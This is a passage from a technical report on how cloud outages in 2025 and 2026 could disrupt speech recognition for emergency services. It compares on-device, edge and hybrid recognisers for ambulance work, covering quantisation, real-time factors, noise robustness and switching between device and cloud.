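A large outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the biggest cloud provider, began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, and lasted about 14 hours. Amazon traced it to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Two copies of an automatic program were updating DynamoDB's entry in the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find each other. One copy fell behind and wrote an outdated version over a newer one. The other then deleted the outdated version during a clean-up, which left the entry empty. DynamoDB was still running, but other software could no longer find it.

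Engineers restored the entry in under three hours. By then the fault had spread to the systems that start new servers and distribute traffic, and these took until the next afternoon to recover. Amazon's call-centre service, Connect, also failed for part of the outage, and people phoning organisations that used it heard busy tones or error messages. The account doesn't name an emergency service among those organisations. According to press reports at the time, Alexa stopped answering many requests.

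In March 2026, drone strikes hit several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Haranas quotes AWS as reporting structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Drone activity disrupted the company's sites in the region again weeks later, and customers had to move their work to other data centres. A customer with no copy of its software elsewhere would have had to make that move during a war. Haranas doesn't say how long the outages lasted or whether they affected emergency services.

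In October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of the three zones in Google's London region. A controller that should have switched the power supply was misconfigured, and Google's services had problems for about six hours. Haranas reports that the failure affected banks, courts and hospitals, but doesn't describe what happened inside the hospitals. Cloud providers divide a region into zones so that customers can spread their software across them. A recogniser running only in the failed zone would probably have stopped, while one spread across all three might have kept working.

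A speech system can also depend on companies its users have never heard of. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and online services, had a six-hour outage in February 2026. A clean-up program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every address route in one of its services, and it withdrew about 1,100 routes before engineers stopped it. Connections then timed out. A paramedic using an assistant behind one of those routes would have got no reply, and the assistant's supplier might have found nothing wrong with its own servers and not recognised Cloudflare as the cause.

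### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

News reports disagree about when the largest outage of 2026 happened and how long it lasted. Grantham-Philips and colleagues, writing for the Associated Press (AP), date it to 11 November. But AP's *Microsoft updates effort to fully restore service after global outage* (2026) reports that the problems started around midday in the United States on Thursday, which was 12 November. Microsoft's final report also gives 12 November.

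365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* summarises the timeline in that report:

| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 November, 16:20 | – |
| End of the effect on users | 13 November, 16:10 | 23 hours 50 minutes |
| Microsoft declares the incident resolved | 14 November, 04:15 | 35 hours 55 minutes |

The outage therefore lasted just under 24 hours by Microsoft's measure. Haranas's figure of more than 24 hours is correct only if it includes the time engineers spent monitoring the repair and clearing delayed email. The length also varied between customers. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, describes losing email for nearly 18 hours.

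Microsoft (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that handle traffic for Exchange Online, its email service. Maintenance had reduced capacity when traffic from the Teams meeting service moved to the same gateways and North American use reached its daily peak. The servers should have handled this combination, but the defect made them stop responding under the extra load. The system automatically redistributed the traffic, which probably put more load on the servers still working.

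Microsoft first announced shortly before 1 p.m. Eastern time that it was investigating, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026). The outage had begun about an hour and a half earlier, so an emergency service that relied on such announcements to decide when to use its backup would have lost that time.

The outage clearly disrupted public agencies' email, but the evidence that it stopped emergency dispatch is much weaker. *Microsoft outage disrupts Valley agencies, but emergency services continue* (Caffrey, 2026) reports that Phoenix-area crews kept going out on emergency calls while local departments had trouble with email and other communications. Baltimore said its city services were operating normally apart from delayed email. Britain's National Health Service called the effect disruptive but said its staff were working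 to keep critical services and appointments going.

No public authority appears to have confirmed that the Microsoft outage stopped 911 calls or dispatch. One news site suggested that 911 itself had failed, citing a rise in user reports from 37 to nearly 300, including some from New York (Cole, 2026, *911 Down reports rise near 300 as Microsoft outage spreads*). Such reports count complaints rather than failed calls, and people may file them because they have read about an outage. New York City's emergency management department warned only about email to city agencies and online services that rely on Microsoft.

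### Speech systems known to have stopped

None of these outages has been shown to have stopped a speech recogniser or voice assistant that an emergency service was using. The best evidence is about general-purpose products.

| Outage | Speech or assistant software reported to have failed | Likely but undocumented effect |
|---|---|---|
| Helene and Sinlaku | None | Cloud recognisers out of reach for crews with no signal |
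| Verizon | None | Cloud assistants unusable on affected phones without Wi-Fi |
| Optus | None | No caller audio for a recogniser to transcribe in the 455 failed calls |
| AWS, October 2025 | Alexa | Failures in other speech products that depended on the same AWS region |
| AWS, Gulf | None | Loss of any recogniser that ran only at the damaged sites |
| Google, London | None | Loss of any recogniser that ran only in the failed zone |
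| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and some Claude services | Loss of emergency tools that used either assistant |

Copilot and Claude are language-model assistants that people can use without speaking. Microsoft's list of affected services doesn't name its Azure speech recogniser, one of the four that Luo and colleagues tested on ambulance simulations. A dispatch centre could therefore have kept its live transcripts while losing the assistant that summarised them or the email account used to send them.

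The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that emergency speech systems are safe from outages. Voice assistants for ambulance crews are still mostly prototypes, so few crews had one that an outage could affect. Outage reports also list the provider's services rather than how customers were using them. If a centre's live translation had failed for an hour in November 2026, call-takers would probably have brought in human interpreters, and the failure might appear only in the centre's own log.

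## Running speech recognition on the device or on a nearby computer

None of the cloud failures of 2025 and 2026 could have stopped a recogniser that ran entirely on a paramedic's phone. Edge computing means running software on the user's device, or on a computer near it, instead of in a remote data centre. Each request then depends on fewer network connections, and plain transcription can work without any, but the recogniser has to fit on a much smaller computer.

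### Where the software can run

| Where the recogniser runs | Connection needed for a transcript | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, glasses or worn computer | None | A flat battery |
| Backpack or vehicle | Wi-Fi or a cable from the microphone | Walking out of range |
| Portable server at the scene | Wi-Fi or a portable cell that the team sets up | Loss of generator power |
| Dispatch centre | The phone or radio link that brings in the speech | A caller with no signal |
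| Mobile operator's premises | A working tower and its link to the operator | A cut cable between the two |

A crew can send the finished record once it has a connection, but it still needs the network to get live advice from a doctor or to check a drug database that changes daily.

TeleEMS, the video-call system by Jin and colleagues, uses a server on the mobile operator's premises or in a local data centre. They cite the backhaul failures during Hurricane Sandy as the reason. If the server is in the operator's core network, the central equipment that its towers connect to, phones can still reach it when the core loses its internet connection. Phones can't reach it when the link between the tower and the core breaks, so the server would then have to be at the tower or travel with a portable cell.

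The paper's other example is the Boston Marathon bombing, when civilians could connect to overloaded cell towers but couldn't reliably upload video. A nearby server wouldn't have solved that problem, because a bystander's video would still have had to go through the same overloaded tower.

### Making a large recogniser fit

A recogniser's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and the device normally holds all of them in memory while it works. The space they take is easy to calculate:

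memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Whisper large-v3 has 1.55 billion parameters, according to Moser and colleagues. The parameters take up 3.1 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, or about 0.8 GB at 4 bits each.

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 1,550 million | 3.1 GB | 1.6 GB | 0.8 GB |
| Whisper Turbo | 809 million | 1.6 GB | 0.8 GB | 0.4 GB |
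| Whisper small | 242 million | 0.5 GB | 0.2 GB | 0.1 GB |
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 0.08 GB | 0.04 GB | 0.02 GB |

A 4 GB computer can't comfortably run a 3.1 GB recogniser, because the computer also needs memory for the audio, the intermediate results and everything else it is running.

Developers have three main ways to shrink a model. The first, pruning, removes parts of it. OpenAI made Whisper Turbo by cutting the decoder of the large model from 32 layers to 4, which removed about 740 million parameters, and then training the rest further. The cut speeds up the model more than it shrinks it, because Whisper runs its encoder once for each 30-second segment but its decoder once for every token. Pruning does not necessarily make a recogniser less accurate. In the German ambulance test, Turbo made fewer errors than the large model.

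Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". For the last word of the adrenaline order, the teacher might give "intravenously" a probability of 0.7 and "intramuscularly" 0.2. The student learns from those probabilities as well as from the right answer, which tells it more about which words are easy to confuse. A common training formula is:

loss = −Σ P_teacher(y) × log P_student(y)

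The sum runs over all possible tokens y, and the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Quantisation keeps every parameter but stores each with fewer bits. The software replaces a parameter w with a whole number q multiplied by a step size s:

w ≈ s × q

With 4 bits, q can take only 16 values, such as −8 to 7. If the step is 0.02, a parameter of 0.137 becomes 7 × 0.02, or 0.14, a small error. But if a parameter of 0.5 shares the same step, the step must grow to about 0.07 to reach it, and a parameter of 0.03 is then rounded to zero. Software therefore divides the parameters into small groups and gives each group its own step.

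The simplest quantisation method rounds every parameter to the nearest step. Others choose the steps to protect the parameters that most affect the output, or keep more bits in sensitive layers. *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026), from Microsoft, compares these approaches on an English recogniser that transcribes speech as it arrives. The model shrank from 2.47 GB to as little as 0.67 GB, and its word error rate stayed within one percentage point of the original's. The recommended 4-bit version had an average word error rate of 8.20% on eight standard test sets. These sets contained no emergency speech, but the result suggests that careful quantisation reduces accuracy far less than loud noise, which added almost 20 points in the German test.

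### Keeping up with live speech

A recogniser that fits in memory may still be too slow. The usual measure is the real-time factor:

real-time factor = processing time / length of the audio

Speech recognition software keeps up with the speaker when its real-time factor, the processing time divided by the length of the audio, is below 1. Above 1, it falls steadily further behind, so at 1.2 the transcript of a ten-minute conversation is finished two minutes late.

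*Real-Time Multimodal Cognitive Assistant for Emergency Medical Services* (Weerasinghe, Janapati and colleagues, 2024) describes CognitiveEMS, an assistant that collects four seconds of speech, transcribes them and suggests a treatment protocol. On a small computer, transcription took 3.65 seconds on average, so the system only just keeps up, with a real-time factor of 3.65/4, or 0.91. The paper gives the size of each piece as 48,000 samples, which at 16,000 samples a second is only three seconds. This is probably an arithmetic slip, but if the software did use three-second pieces, the factor would be 1.22 and the system would fall behind.

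The real-time factor also doesn't measure the full delay that a paramedic notices. CognitiveEMS took 3.78 seconds from the start of transcription to the suggestion, which met the researchers' four-second target. But transcription starts only after a four-second piece of audio has been recorded, so a suggestion based on a word at the start of that piece arrives nearly eight seconds after the paramedic says the word. A paramedic who wanted to check a drug before injecting it would probably find that slow.

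Speeds on small devices vary widely. *Efficient Deep Speech Understanding at the Edge* (2023) reports that models compressed for small devices could need more than ten seconds to process a few seconds of speech. In *Conformer-Based Speech Recognition On Extreme Edge-Computing Devices*, Xu, Jin and colleagues reached a real-time factor of 0.19 on small wearables by adapting the model and its calculations to the hardware. At that speed, the three-second adrenaline order takes about 0.6 seconds to process. This should also save energy, since the processor can be idle about four-fifths of the time, whereas the one in CognitiveEMS is hardly ever idle.

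Whisper is badly suited to short spoken commands because its encoder always processes a full 30-second segment, even if 27 seconds of it are silence. Software Mansion's *Inference Time*, a page of phone benchmarks, compares the smallest Whisper model, Whisper-tiny, with Moonshine-tiny, a recogniser that accepts shorter audio. At the same "balanced" setting, Moonshine-tiny produced 10.4 to 20 tokens a second, depending on the phone, and Whisper-tiny produced 5 to 7.9.

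Recognisers built for live use avoid most of the waiting. The recommended version in *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* has an algorithmic latency of 0.56 seconds, compared with the four seconds that CognitiveEMS waits at the same stage. Algorithmic latency is the delay that would remain on an infinitely fast computer, because the model needs a little of the audio that follows a word before it can output that word. Computation adds to this delay, but the model ran comfortably faster than real time on an ordinary processor without a graphics chip.

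### Four systems built for ambulance work

Researchers have built four systems for ambulance work that don't use a remote cloud. The error rates in the table are comparable only between the first two, which Weerasinghe and colleagues tested on the same recordings. The other tests used different recordings.

| System | Hardware | Recogniser | Word error rate | Response time | Connection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
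| EMSAssist | Phone | EMSConformer | 61.8% on spoken incident reports | 4.2 s | None |
| CognitiveEMS | Smart glasses and a 4 GB computer | Whisper-tiny | 29.0% on the same reports | 3.78 s | Local Wi-Fi |
| EMSGlass | Google Glass and a backpack computer | Whisper small or medium | 5.6% for one person reading out symptoms | No comparable figure | Local Wi-Fi |
| TeleEMS | Server with three graphics processors | Whisper small or medium | Lowest of 12 recognisers on scripted calls | No comparable figure | Mobile network as far as the server |

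*EMSAssist* is the only one of the four that runs entirely on a phone, so it can work without a network. The paramedic records a description of the patient, a recogniser with 10 million parameters transcribes it, and a small language model picks likely protocols. Its developers report that the right protocol was among the first five suggestions more than 96% of the time. They set a limit of five seconds, and a recorded demonstration took 4.56 seconds.

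Those results depended on the kind of speech. According to Weerasinghe and colleagues, the EMSAssist test recordings contained isolated medical terms and fragments, whereas a real patient might describe "a ton of bricks" on the chest. They retrained both EMSAssist models on their own data and tested them on ten longer spoken reports from an ambulance service. The phone version of the recogniser got 61.8% of the words wrong, and the right protocol was among the first three suggestions only 20% of the time. A rival team ran this comparison on a server instead of the phone, but the setup alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

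In CognitiveEMS, smart glasses stream sound and video over Wi-Fi to an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a single-board computer with 4 GB of memory. The researchers trained the smallest Whisper model on acted emergencies, medical phrases and synthetic speech. For the synthetic speech, they had GPT-4 write sentences around 703 drugs, symptoms, procedures and call types from real patient reports, so that rare terms would appear in training. The next size of Whisper needed more resources than the Jetson had when it ran alongside the rest of the system.

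The extra training helped less than the researchers' main comparison with EMSAssist suggests. On the Jetson, the error rate was 29.0% with it and 30.1% without it. The choice of computer made a bigger difference. A desktop machine with a powerful graphics card ran the same trained model with an error rate of 26.6% and took 0.16 seconds for each piece of audio instead of 3.65. It could also run the larger Whisper model, which had an error rate of 22.5%. An ambulance can carry such a computer more easily than a paramedic can, which is a reason to put the recogniser in the vehicle when the crew works close to it.

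On the Jetson, the right protocol was the system's first suggestion for 60% of the reports and among its first three for 75%. These figures come from only ten recordings, which crews had made after the incident. The researchers also fed the audio in from a file, so the response time doesn't include sending it over Wi-Fi from the glasses.

EMSGlass, the smart-glasses system that Jin and colleagues described in November 2025, uses a larger recogniser and a larger computer. A second crew member carries a small PC with 16 GB of memory in a backpack. The glasses send it speech, readings of vital signs and images over Wi-Fi, and it returns a protocol, a drug and a dose. The glasses check the speed of the link about once a second and use the backpack computer only if that saves time:

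transfer time + processing time in the backpack < processing time on the glasses

A small model that finds objects in an image took 3.2 seconds on Google Glass and 0.08 seconds on the backpack computer, so sending data to the computer is usually worthwhile. In a building, moving the glasses from the same room as the computer to six rooms away, 30 metres, hardly changed the total time for speech and vital signs. Images took noticeably longer because they contain far more data.

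EMSGlass also saves time by storing the result of processing the speech. One emergency can produce up to 30 readings of vital signs, and standard software would process the original speech again each time a new reading arrived. EMSGlass processes only the new reading, which made handling whole sequences of inputs 1.9 to 11.7 times faster. This doesn't speed up the first transcript, which is the one a paramedic waits for after speaking.

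EMSGlass also has by far the lowest error rate in the table. On one person's Google Glass recordings, Whisper-medium got 5.6% of the words wrong, compared with 31.5% for Whisper-tiny. But Jin and colleagues measured the system's speed with Whisper-tiny, so their results don't show that a crew can have both the low error rate and that speed.

If the backpack computer fails, the glasses keep working on their own, using stored results that are at most one step old. They would have to use a smaller recogniser, because Whisper small and medium didn't fit in the memory of the glasses or of the test phone. Quantisation might make Whisper small fit, since it would need only about 0.1 GB at 4 bits, but it could still be too slow on such a weak processor.

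TeleEMS works earlier in the emergency, while the ambulance is on its way. A bystander's phone sends sound and video to a server, which transcribes the conversation, estimates the patient's heart rate from tiny colour changes in the face, and suggests what to do. The dispatcher sees the results on a screen and the crew sees them on smart glasses. Jin and colleagues ran the server on a university campus network and tested the accuracy of the suggestions on scripted conversations, so their results don't show how the system would behave on a mobile network with its internet link cut.

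### A hospital system and 1,270 damaged recordings

A hospital system comes closer to what a modern field server could run. In *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System*, Dhiman, Haque and colleagues (2026) put Whisper large-v3 and a medical language model on one Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer with 64 GB of memory. They built the system for meetings where specialists decide how to treat breast cancer. To keep patients' details inside the hospital, they designed it so that no audio or text leaves the device.

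To test the recogniser, the researchers wrote ten synthetic discussions, had a text-to-speech program read them in British and Indian accents, and made 127 altered copies of each. They combined alterations such as background noise down to 0 dB, room echo, overlapping voices, changes of speed and pitch, and short dropouts. They deliberately made some copies almost unintelligible.

They sorted the 1,270 recordings by word information lost, a relative of the word error rate:

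word information lost = 1 − H² / (N × M)

H is the number of correct words, N the number of words spoken and M the number of words in the transcript. If a recogniser gets one word of the six-word adrenaline order wrong, the result is 1 − 25/36, or 0.31. Unlike the word error rate, this measure can't exceed 1, so a transcript in which the recogniser keeps repeating the same words distorts an average less.

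Recordings with a loss below 0.4 mostly had background noise or a changed pitch. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the main problems were echo and partly overlapping voices. At 0.8 and above, where the transcripts were nearly useless, most recordings combined overlapping speech, altered speed and echo. All three are common in emergencies, and a crew shouting over one another in a stairwell would produce them together. However, some test recordings ran at twice normal speed, which is faster than people talk even in a crisis.

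| Recogniser | Average word error rate | Three worst results | Clinical phrases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 39% | 303%, 244%, 205% | 56% |
| WhisperX | 41% | 397%, 356%, 194% | 60% |
| Parakeet | 37% | 119%, 98%, 96% | 52% |
| Amazon Transcribe Medical | 36% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 59% |

Amazon's product runs in the cloud, and the other three can run locally. Their average scores are close, so a cloud service would have improved accuracy little on this material. The worst cases differ much more. Whisper's contained large amounts of extra text, while an empty transcript has an error rate of 100%. An empty transcript is much safer for a patient record because someone will notice it.

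The researchers then improved Whisper without retraining it. They cut out long silences and adjusted its settings, but used the new settings only when a program classified the recording as noisy. This brought its average error rate to 36.4%, within 0.6 points of Amazon's, although they had chosen the settings on these same recordings. Two recordings of real specialists re-enacting past cases are a fairer test. The error rate fell from 62% to 49% on the first and from 27% to 21% on the second. But Whisper also found fewer of the clinical phrases, down from 31% to 28% on the first and from 63% to 58% on the second. The tuning fixed ordinary words but lost some medical ones, and the medical ones would matter more to an ambulance service.

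### Language models without the cloud

A voice assistant needs a language model as well as a recogniser, and the language model is usually far bigger. Dhiman and colleagues tried two on their 64 GB computer: MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters at 8 bits, and Palmyra-Med, with 70 billion at 3 bits. Multiplying parameters by bits gives 27 GB for MedGemma and about 26 GB for Palmyra-Med, but the actual files were 31.8 and 31.9 GB. Quantised files are usually larger than this estimate because they also store the step sizes and keep some parts at higher precision, so a buyer should allow about a fifth more.

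Palmyra-Med, the larger model, did worse than MedGemma. It often summarised discussions when it should have extracted the details, and it left out parts of the longer discussions. Heavy quantisation may have made it less accurate, but its answers were also limited to half the length allowed for MedGemma. When memory is fixed, a smaller model at higher precision can be the better choice.

Dhiman and colleagues gave MedGemma the relevant passages from British treatment guidelines and compared its suggestions with ChatGPT-5.2's. For each of six patients, the models answered "yes", "no" or "not enough information" for 66 possible treatments. MedGemma answered yes for 32% of the treatments that the specialists had chosen, and ChatGPT for 14%. This is the paper's main result, but it depends on counting "not enough information" as a no. If those answers are counted as yes, the figures are 91% for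 ChatGPT and 83% for MedGemma. ChatGPT also found more of the chosen treatments when both models gave free-text advice. Six patients are too few to say which model is better, and the specialists' choices don't resemble the decisions a paramedic makes in seconds. The comparison suggests that a model on a portable computer can perform in the same range as a cloud model from a few months earlier.

Specialised training can make a much smaller model useful for a narrow task. TeleEMS uses EMSLlama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to pick symptoms out of faulty transcripts and correct them, for example by turning "arts" back into "ARDS". Jin and colleagues trained it by low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters W₀ alone and adds the product of two small matrices:

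W = W₀ + BA

A layer with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million parameters. At the rank of 16 that Jin and colleagues used, the matrices B and A together have only about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. An ambulance service could therefore store one general model and several small add-ons, perhaps one for each language or region.

EMSLlama extracted exactly the right symptoms from 89% of Whisper-medium's transcripts, against 57% for GPT-4o, a cloud model that is now well behind the best. The comparison favours EMSLlama, because its training examples appear to contain transcribed symptoms from the same 40 scripted conversations as the test. The difference also had little effect on the next step, choosing a protocol. With Whisper-small's transcripts, the right protocol was among the system's first three choices 89% of the time using EMSLlama and 87% using GPT-4o. Without symptom extraction,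 the best result from any recogniser's transcripts was 75%, so both models helped.

Phones can now run small language models too, but the model competes with everything else on the phone for access to memory. *Inference in the Shadows* (Xin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model running in the background raised the rate of visible stutters in other apps by 153%, while the model slowed by less than 2%. A paramedic who asks the assistant a question while following a map or filling in a record on the same phone would see the screen stutter more often until the answer is complete.

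## Limits of local processing and switching between device and cloud

A recogniser on the device keeps working when the network fails, but it is usually smaller than a cloud recogniser, and small recognisers lose more accuracy in noise. The device can also run out of power, overheat or break, and without a network its user can't share the results. Many designs therefore combine local and cloud processing, but switching between them can cause new failures.

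### Small recognisers in loud noise

*Stride-k Subsampling* (2026), a paper mainly about making Whisper faster, also directly compares two model sizes. The researchers tested both models on the same 200 sentences read aloud, with a steady hiss added, and measured the word error rate (WER) at different signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs).

| SNR | Whisper small | Whisper large-v3 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
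| No added noise | 4.72% | 4.21% | 0.5 |
| 20 dB | 4.84% | 4.38% | 0.5 |
| 10 dB | 7.87% | 5.04% | 2.8 |
| 5 dB | 12.65% | 7.32% | 5.3 |
| 0 dB | 27.73% | 15.34% | 12.4 |

The small model made 12% more errors than the large one without noise and 81% more at 0 dB, when the noise was as loud as the speech. A service that compared them only on speech without noise would see little reason to pay for the larger computer that the large model needs.

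Recorded noise also widens the gap between smaller and larger models. For *ASR Under Noise*, Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues (2025) trained four Whisper models on Javanese and Sundanese, two languages of Indonesia, and tested them at nine noise levels. After both had trained on noisy speech, the medium model's word error rate (WER) for Sundanese was 1.4 points higher than large-v3's in clean audio, 5.1 points higher at 0 dB and 9.2 at −5 dB. In extreme noise, larger models lose this advantage because every model fails. At −15 dB in Javanese, the smallest model had a WER of 108% and large-v3 had 124%.

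Echo also raises error rates more in smaller models. In *Whisper-RIR-Mega*, it added 7.4 points to the WER of Whisper small and 5.9 to Whisper medium, compared with 2.3 for large-v3. But even without echo, the models' error rates were between 29% and 55%, which is strangely high for read speech, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

A very small recogniser might cope better with engine noise than with a crowd. *Oído* (2026) describes one that runs on a $5 microcontroller. Car noise at 5 dB raised its WER by less than 0.3 points, while cafeteria noise, which includes other people talking, raised it by 4.7 to 6.0 points.

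Quantisation usually does less harm than switching to a smaller model. In *On the Impact of Quantization and Pruning of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Pimentel, Guimarães and colleagues (2023) found that 8-bit storage made almost no difference to wav2vec 2.0 at SNRs from 20 dB down to 0 dB. Removing up to 30% of the parameters did more harm, especially below 15 dB. *NAVIR* (2026) reports that quantisation had a similarly small effect on a robot's recogniser, raising its WER in noise from 21.0% to 22.5%.

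Below 8 bits, small models lose more accuracy than large ones. *Quantizing Whisper* (Söhler, Irigoyen and Kirkedal, 2025) reports that one 4-bit method raised the WER of Whisper small by 0.1 points on easy speakers and 1.6 on harder ones. For the smallest Whisper model, the increases were 3.6 and 8.5 points. In *Any-Rate* (2026), the WER of large-v3 at 4 bits stayed within 0.05 points of the original model's. At 2 bits, one method made large-v3 unusable, and it transcribed 14% of the recordings in a set of clear speech as "Thank you."

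These 4-bit tests suggest that a device with enough memory should run a large model at 4 bits instead of a small one at 16, although none of them added noise. At 4 bits, Whisper large-v3 needs only about 0.3 GB more memory than Whisper small at 16.

The larger model may be too slow anyway. According to *NPUsper* (2026), Whisper medium's encoder alone took more than four seconds on a laptop with a Snapdragon X Plus processor, too long for live transcription. Using fewer bits doesn't always make a model faster, since one of the 4-bit versions that Söhler and colleagues tested took 28% longer than the original on an ordinary processor.

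Shortcuts that save time can also fail in noise. *Stride-k Subsampling* describes dropping every second input to Whisper's encoder. For the small model, this raised the word error rate by 2.7 points in clean audio but by 60.7 points, to 88%, at 0 dB. Dropping every second encoder output instead added less than a point at every noise level, but it doesn't reduce the encoder's computation.

### When local recognisers beat the cloud

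Cloud recognisers aren't always more accurate than local ones. In the TeleEMS test by Jin and colleagues, Whisper small and medium were more accurate than Google's cloud services on scripted speech without emergency noise. This is weak evidence of how they would compare on a phone next to a siren.

Cloud systems did best in other emergency tests. The online service recapp came first in the German ambulance test by Moser and colleagues, and Gemini came first on the samples that Weerasinghe and colleagues checked.

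A recogniser's training probably matters more than where it runs. Because recapp is based on Whisper, its maker could in principle install it in an ambulance. A local model also stays the same until someone updates it. Moser and colleagues note that recapp changes continuously, so a service that chose it because of their March 2025 test may now be using a different version.

### Battery, heat, water and impact

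With a cloud assistant, the provider's computers do most of the work. A local assistant needs its own power for that work, and its running time is easy to estimate:

running time = battery capacity / average power

For example, a 100 watt-hour battery, about the size of a large laptop's, lasts ten hours at 10 watts and two and a half hours at 40 watts. A 12-hour shift at 40 watts would take nearly five of these batteries, and more in cold weather, when batteries deliver less energy.

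Heavy computing also heats the processor, and most devices then slow it down to prevent damage. The small computer in the CognitiveEMS ambulance assistant needed 0.91 seconds to process each second of speech. If heat cut its speed by 20%, it would need 1.14 seconds and fall more than 80 seconds behind in a ten-minute conversation. A recogniser that normally needs only 0.19 seconds would still keep up.

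*Adaptive Edge-Cloud Inference for Speech-to-Action Systems* (Jalili Torkamani and Zarin, 2025) gives overheating as a reason to share work with the cloud. The processor in the researchers' voice-control system averaged 46°C, four degrees below the limit they set. However, they deliberately altered some of the readings to make the system switch more often, so the average doesn't show how hot the device became.

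Equipment at a disaster scene has to survive rain, dust and falls. A phone with an IP67 rating keeps out dust and can survive 30 minutes under a metre of water, but water or dirt over the microphone can still muffle speech. A sealed case traps heat because it has no openings for a fan.

Six ambulance workers tried the EMSGlass smart glasses in a simulated emergency. One told Jin and colleagues that the glasses could easily fall off in rain or while the wearer was carrying a patient along a trail. Another said they worked when the wearer stood still, but in an emergency "it just doesn't stay put". Their suggestions included a rear support band and buttons that work with gloves.

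A server in a dispatch centre or beside a cell tower avoids most of these problems. But the same power cut or flood can disable both the server and the tower, which also cuts crews off from the cloud.

### What still needs a network

| Function | What a device can do offline | What it can't do offline |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | Record a request for help | Tell anyone about the request |
| Patient records | Show records the crew has already downloaded | Find a new patient's allergies |
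| Maps | Show stored roads and hydrants | Show new road closures or where other crews are |
| Translation | Translate languages already on the device | Add a language the crew didn't expect |
| Drug and treatment lists | Use the last version downloaded | Receive corrections |

A transcript that the device can't send may help only the person holding the device. If a trapped firefighter says "mayday" and the offline device transcribes it correctly, nobody else receives the message. An ordinary radio call might still get through, so a voice assistant can't replace the radio.

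Less common languages need larger models. After training on Sundanese, Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 3.7% on the clean recordings that Pranida and colleagues used, while the smallest Whisper model had 40.4%. The smallest model's word error rate in clear English is about 8%.

*Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes an open speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. Its largest version has 7 billion parameters, which take up 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter or 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Translation needs a further model. An ambulance could carry a computer able to run both, but most phones would struggle.

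Offline lists also go out of date. One EMSGlass tester pointed out that each area has different drugs. If a crew's device hasn't received the latest list, its recogniser may favour a drug the ambulance no longer carries. Crews could update their devices at the station, and the screen could show the list's date.

### How hybrid systems choose

*Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (2026), a survey of speech recognition in robots, describes hybrid designs as often the most practical compromise. In one of its examples, a robot uses Vosk for offline commands and Google's cloud service when it has a connection. This approach needs only a reliable way to test the connection.

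*Toward Super Agent System with Hybrid AI Routers* (2025) proposes trying a small local language model first and sending only the harder requests to the cloud. The software then has to judge when the local answer isn't good enough, and for speech, confidence scores are unreliable for this. Dhiman and colleagues chose their recogniser's settings using a program that rates background noise from 1 (very noisy) to 5 (clean). A hybrid system could use the same rating to send noisy speech to a larger model.

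The device and the cloud can also work at the same time. In *Cloud-Boosted Low-Compute Multi-Channel Speech Enhancement* (2026), the device removes noise while a server sends it results from a larger model. The design accounts for network delay and adds less than 5% to the device's computation.

The system that Jalili Torkamani and Zarin built always transcribes speech on the device, then chooses where to interpret the command. It uses the local language model in either of two cases:

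- the network delay to OpenAI's server is more than 150 milliseconds
- the processor is more than 80% busy and hotter than 50°C

The rule that switches a hot device to a local language model seems backwards, because running the model locally adds to the load on a processor that is already hot and busy. A hot device with a good connection should send the work to the cloud.

In a test with 80 spoken commands, the cloud model, GPT-3.5, produced the right command for 31 of the 43 it received (72%), and the local model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, did so for 7 of 37 (19%). Both models were old, so a current pair should do better. The system also fills in missing details from the user's history. If someone says "turn on the light", it picks the light that person turns on most often. This is convenient at home, but it could add the usual route of administration to a drug order when the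 paramedic wanted a different one.

### Switching without losing speech

A device can detect a failing link by sending regular test messages and waiting for replies. The EMSGlass glasses instead time the transfer of a file, which is more informative because a tiny test message may get through quickly even when the link is too slow for speech or images. In a walking test by Jin and colleagues, glasses that could switch to their own processor when the Wi-Fi became unstable finished sooner than glasses that kept sending data.

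The software also needs a rule for how many failed tests justify a switch. Suppose the device sends one test message a second and a healthy link loses 5% of them at random. Software that switches after one missing reply would switch unnecessarily about every 20 seconds. If it waits for three missing replies in a row, it switches unnecessarily only about every 2.3 hours, but it takes about three seconds to detect a real failure, which is long enough to lose the whole adrenaline order. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so false alarms would be more common than this.

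A single threshold can also make the system switch back and forth. If the delay hovers around 150 milliseconds, one request may go to the cloud and the next to a much weaker local model. Using two thresholds prevents most of this switching. For example, the device could switch to the local model when the delay exceeds 150 milliseconds and return to the cloud only after the delay has stayed below 100 milliseconds for half a minute.

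To avoid losing words during a switch, the device can keep all audio until the server confirms that it has transcribed it. Uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples a second takes up 32,000 bytes a second, so even a 12-hour shift needs only about 1.4 GB. After the switch, the local recogniser must work through the stored audio while new speech arrives:

catch-up time = backlog × r / (1 − r)

A recogniser with a real-time factor of 0.19 clears a ten-second backlog in about 2.3 seconds, but one with a factor of 0.91 takes 101 seconds. Loading a large model can add several more seconds, so the recogniser should already be in memory before the link fails.

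If the device replays too much audio, the same order can appear twice in the transcript. Timestamps on the audio let the software remove the overlap.

### Two versions of one record

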